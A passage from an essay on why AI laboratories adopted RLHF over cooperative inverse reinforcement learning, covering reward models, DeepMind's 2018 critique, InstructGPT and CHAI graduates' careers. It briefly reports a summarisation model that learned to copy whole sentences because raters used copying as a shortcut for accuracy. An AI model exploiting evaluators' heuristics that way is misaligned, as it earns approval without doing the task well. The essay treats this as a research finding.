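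The rule fails when the assistant could still find something out. Suppose half the predictors value an action at +4 and half at −2, and a safe alternative is worth 0.5. The action averages 1, so the agent takes it. An assistant that could ask first, at a price of 0.1, would take the action only if it was worth 4, and would average

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 2.15.$$

In the 2017 system built by Christiano and colleagues, a separate procedure decides what to ask the person, and the agent earns nothing for prompting a useful question. The procedure sends the person the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagree most. If three predictors put the chance that the person prefers the left clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, that pair goes to the person before one with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. But predictors can disagree about clips that make no difference to what the agent should do. Christiano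 and colleagues call the rule crude and found that it made results worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the information, as an ideal assistant in a CIRL game does.

Christiano and colleagues used a more cautious model of human choice than the off-switch game, in which the chance that a person errs shrinks almost to nothing as the stakes rise. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however different the clips are. Even if the predictors put all the probability on one clip, this leaves a 5% chance that the person picks the other. The penalty for a surprising choice therefore can't exceed $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3, which limits the damage from one careless click.

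Much of this disappeared when OpenAI moved to language models. Ziegler and colleagues trained a single reward model on human choices among four samples of text, without looking for samples on which predictors disagreed. To stop the language model from drifting into text that the reward model couldn't judge, they subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x, y) = \hat r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

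Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\rho$ the original model and $\pi$ the model in training. If training has made a reply 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3. The penalty handles uncertainty about the reward by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The model doesn't identify what is uncertain or get clarification from anyone. Ouyang and colleagues also trained InstructGPT on a single reward score.

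Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarising articles shows what can go wrong when training relies on a poor model of human judgement. After 60,000 human judgements, their language model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Raters preferred its summaries to ones that people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Allowing for random errors wouldn't have fixed this, because the raters consistently made the same error. When picking the best of four samples from the model, where guessing would give 25% agreement, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a hired rater agreed only 46% of the time.

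### What DeepMind made of CIRL

Leike and colleagues discuss CIRL at some length in their 2018 agenda and explain why they didn't adopt it. They propose *reward modelling*, the general approach behind RLHF, and treat CIRL as a formal two-player model of the same process.

Their first complaint is that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior. This is true, but a prior leaves more room for error. It only has to give the true reward some probability, which evidence can then raise, whereas a wrong reward function stays wrong. The paperclip-maker that is unsure only of humanity's favourite colour gives the true reward no probability, so evidence cannot correct it.

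They also argue that the best pair of policies is unrealistic, because nobody can prescribe how a user behaves. An efficient pair might have the user transmit θ in some code, leaving the assistant with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But a user who could do that could have written down the reward function. The objection applies even to Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, where the person is looking at a blueprint and would hand it over if the rules allowed it. It is weaker when researchers fix a human model and solve only for the assistant's best response. The person then needs to act on θ but not state it, and people often recognise what they want without being able to describe it. Leike and colleagues add that people don't know all their own preferences, a problem Chan was working on at about the same time.

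Even so, Leike and colleagues credited CIRL with "two important insights" that also motivated their own agenda. One is that an agent can optimise a hidden reward function, which helps when people can't give feedback on everything it does. The other is that much of the difficulty lies in finding efficient ways for users to communicate what they want. They also wanted agents to defer to a person or act cautiously when the reward model was unsure, as the robot does in the off-switch game. They thought this would need better uncertainty estimates than neural networks could then provide for unfamiliar inputs. They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and when it should disobey, citing Milli and colleagues' paper on obedience for the second.

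DeepMind's researchers therefore knew the framework well and gave technical reasons for choosing something else. At least for DeepMind in 2018, this counts against the view that laboratories passed over assistance games because they had not examined them properly.

They favoured reward modelling for practical reasons. They wanted a method that would keep working as systems improved and wouldn't make an aligned agent more expensive or less capable than an unaligned one. They called their agenda "shovel-ready" because researchers could start experiments immediately, using any video game with a score. Researchers could hide the score from the agent, use it to generate artificial feedback, and then use it to check what the agent had learned. CIRL had no such test bed, because a game with a score has no second player whose behaviour the agent must interpret.

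### Where the assistant came from

Shah's other claim, that CIRL did little to produce the assistant form, fits the evidence better. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues say they aim to train models to act in accordance with the user's intention, citing Leike and colleagues. Leike and colleagues credit the first formal treatment of the problem to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey and name the CIRL paper among later refinements. These two citations connect CIRL to InstructGPT only through the statement of the goal, to which others also contributed.

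Askell and colleagues come closer to the theory without citing it. In an appendix they call agent A "maximally aligned" with agent B if A's only desire is to see B's desires satisfied, which is almost the shared reward of an assistance game. They note that such an agent can still go wrong if it is mistaken about what B wants, which an assistance game represents with the hidden parameter θ. They want the assistant to ask follow-up questions when it needs more information. They also considered adding "handleable", meaning responsive to feedback and instructions, to their criteria of helpful, honest and harmless, citing a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and others.

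Their references include the 2017 paper on human preferences, but no paper on CIRL and nothing by Russell. Perhaps they reached the idea independently, since anyone who tries to define a perfectly helpful agent is likely to arrive at something similar. Or perhaps it was common enough in the field by 2021 that it no longer seemed to need a citation. They used it to define a goal, and their experiments don't depend on it.

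Askell and colleagues also found a simple way to make a language model behave like an assistant. Two of them wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful AI. They wrote it before they had any tests to aim at and didn't optimise it. Given this prompt, a model trained only to predict text continued in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the AI refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues then trained a model to act as if the prompt were always there. Making a language model act as an assistant thus required no model of a second player, because its training data already included a great deal of text about people helping one another.

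Customers also shaped the form. OpenAI trained InstructGPT mainly on requests that people had typed into its website for trying out models. Nearly half of these requests were for generating text of some kind, and only 8.4% were chat. A company that starts from such requests will end up with something like an assistant, whatever theory its researchers favour.

Anthropic did use some work from Berkeley directly. Askell and colleagues tested their models on five sets of questions about ethics, covering justice, virtue, duty, utilitarianism and everyday morality. Dan Hendrycks, a CHAI doctoral student, and Andrew Critch, a CHAI research scientist, helped write the paper that introduced them. The questions have nothing to do with assistance games, and because they can score any existing model, a laboratory could use them without accepting any theory.

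### What the graduates did

Five of CHAI's former doctoral students went to the large laboratories: Shah, Milli, Michael Dennis, Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins. Shah, Milli and Dennis had worked on assistance games at Berkeley, where Dennis co-authored Shah's paper comparing assistance with reward learning.

Shah, the graduate best placed to bring the framework into a laboratory, decided against it. He explained in the 2023 exchange that he had turned to a problem he finds more pressing, and he has defended his reasons in public. The other four had also studied topics that a laboratory can use without the two-player game, such as recommender systems, which are central to Meta's business, and the design of training environments.

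No public evidence shows that any of the five pursued assistance games after they left. The 2025 catalogue of safety research doesn't name any of them among the field's researchers. This evidence covers only publications, and the graduates may have argued for the idea inside their companies. CHAI's biography of Dragan mentions only her Berkeley post, but the page is out of date, so it can't show whether she has also worked for a laboratory.

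The researchers who developed learning from human preferences also changed employers, but they had already made their method work on deep networks and could keep using it. Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he was one of two team leaders on InstructGPT. Amodei and Brown went from OpenAI to Anthropic and co-authored its first paper on language assistants. A graduate who knew CIRL in 2020 could bring a definition, some theorems and experience with small games, but would have had to start a research project and persuade a manager to fund it before using them on a product.

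### Two ideas of the same years

CIRL and learning from human preferences appeared a year apart. Both were meant to teach a machine a goal that nobody could write down, but adopting them required very different work from a laboratory.

| | CIRL, 2016 | Human preferences, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What a laboratory needed | A set of possible rewards, a prior, a model of how people act and a way to solve a POMDP | A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, a reward predictor and contractors to compare clips |
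| Human time | A person in the game throughout, or a simulated one | 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment |
| What it was compared with | A robot taught by an expert who acts as if alone, in a small navigation game | Reinforcement learning with the true score |
| Result | Better, with a simulated teacher | Nearly as good on most tasks, better on some |
| Software | General POMDP solvers, practical only for small games | Existing reinforcement learning code; in 2019, OpenAI's code for language models |
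| Fit with language models | Needed a simulated user and a hidden task for each conversation | A language model with a new final layer could predict the choices |

Human time was the main constraint. Christiano and colleagues estimated that reinforcement learning systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A person who had to play alongside the agent for 1,000 hours would spend 25 working weeks on one training run. Christiano's contractors instead compared short clips, taking 3 to 5 seconds on average, so the 700 comparisons for a simulated robot took between 35 minutes and an hour. Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole runs. Using short clips helped Christiano and colleagues collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

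A simulated person would have solved the cost problem, but nobody had a convincing one for open-ended tasks until language models could play a user. RLHF left out the second player, the part a laboratory could least afford.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Christiano and colleagues compared their method with training on the true score, which every reinforcement learning group already used. Their method came close with little feedback, and it taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that had no score, with about an hour of human time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot learns more from a teacher than from an expert simply doing the task. That result is interesting, but a laboratory couldn't infer from it that its own agents would improve.

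Language models widened the gap. Ziegler and colleagues turned a copy of the language model into a reward model by giving it a new final layer that outputs a number. People preferred text from a model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original model's text 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. The team released code, a smaller trained model and some of the human judgements, so other groups could start from a working example.

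Three years later, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on example replies and rankings from 40 contractors. People preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the judges came from the same pool as the people who had supplied the training data, but raters who had supplied none liked InstructGPT about as much.

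### What carried each idea

The table sets out the ways an idea could have travelled and what each is known to have delivered to the laboratories.

| Carrier | Example | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and theorems | CIRL | Citations: a comparison by Christiano and colleagues, and a discussion by Leike and colleagues that adopted two of its insights |
| Doctoral graduates | Shah, Dennis, Toyer, Watkins, Milli | Staff, with no public sign of assistance games in their work there |
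| Books | *Human Compatible* and Russell and Norvig's textbook | Wide awareness of the case against fixed objectives; no known trained model |
| Code and benchmarks | The ethics questions; OpenAI's 2019 code | Use in experiments, including tests of Anthropic's early models |
| A result that beats the current method | InstructGPT | Trained models that customers used |

Assistance games had no counterpart to the last row before 2025. AssistanceZero then beat imitation in Minecraft, and the 2026 work on simulated users beat untrained models in conversation, but neither included a comparison with RLHF on the same language model.

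One could conclude that the books, students and citations never mattered, because assistance games were not ready to be put into a product and the use of human preferences would have spread anyway. Much of the evidence fits this interpretation. Leike and colleagues rejected CIRL for technical reasons, Shah rejected it after years of working on it, and its supporters didn't solve a large game until 2025.

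Whether a method is ready depends partly on who works on it. Learning from human preferences wasn't ready in 2012 either. Akrour and colleagues had tried it on small problems with hand-designed features, and Wilson and colleagues had tested it with simulated feedback. It became ready because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind spent years on it, with deep networks, paid contractors and plenty of computing power. InstructGPT came five years after the Atari games, and the summarising model that copied its sentences from the source text came in between. Nobody is known to have made a comparable effort on assistance games inside a laboratory. The method might have failed anyway, since it needed a good model of the human, while learning from preferences worked with a crude one. But "not ready" describes an idea in a given year, and assistance games would probably have been in a different state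 if Legg or Amodei had co-written the CIRL paper.

This comparison can't settle which factor was decisive. Human preferences had authors inside the laboratories, lower costs, a baseline that laboratories cared about and an easy fit with language models. Apart from Abbeel's time at OpenAI, CIRL had none of these advantages, so any one of the four could explain the outcome. Ideas that had only some of them would be more informative. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Christiano, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, who were all at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018, and its early evidence was an experiment in which debaters helped a weak program classify simple images from a few pixels. Debate had authors inside a laboratory but no result that beat the current method. If it has stayed out of the training of deployed models, then having those authors wasn't enough, but if laboratories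 have adopted it, CIRL's main handicap may have been that it came from a university.
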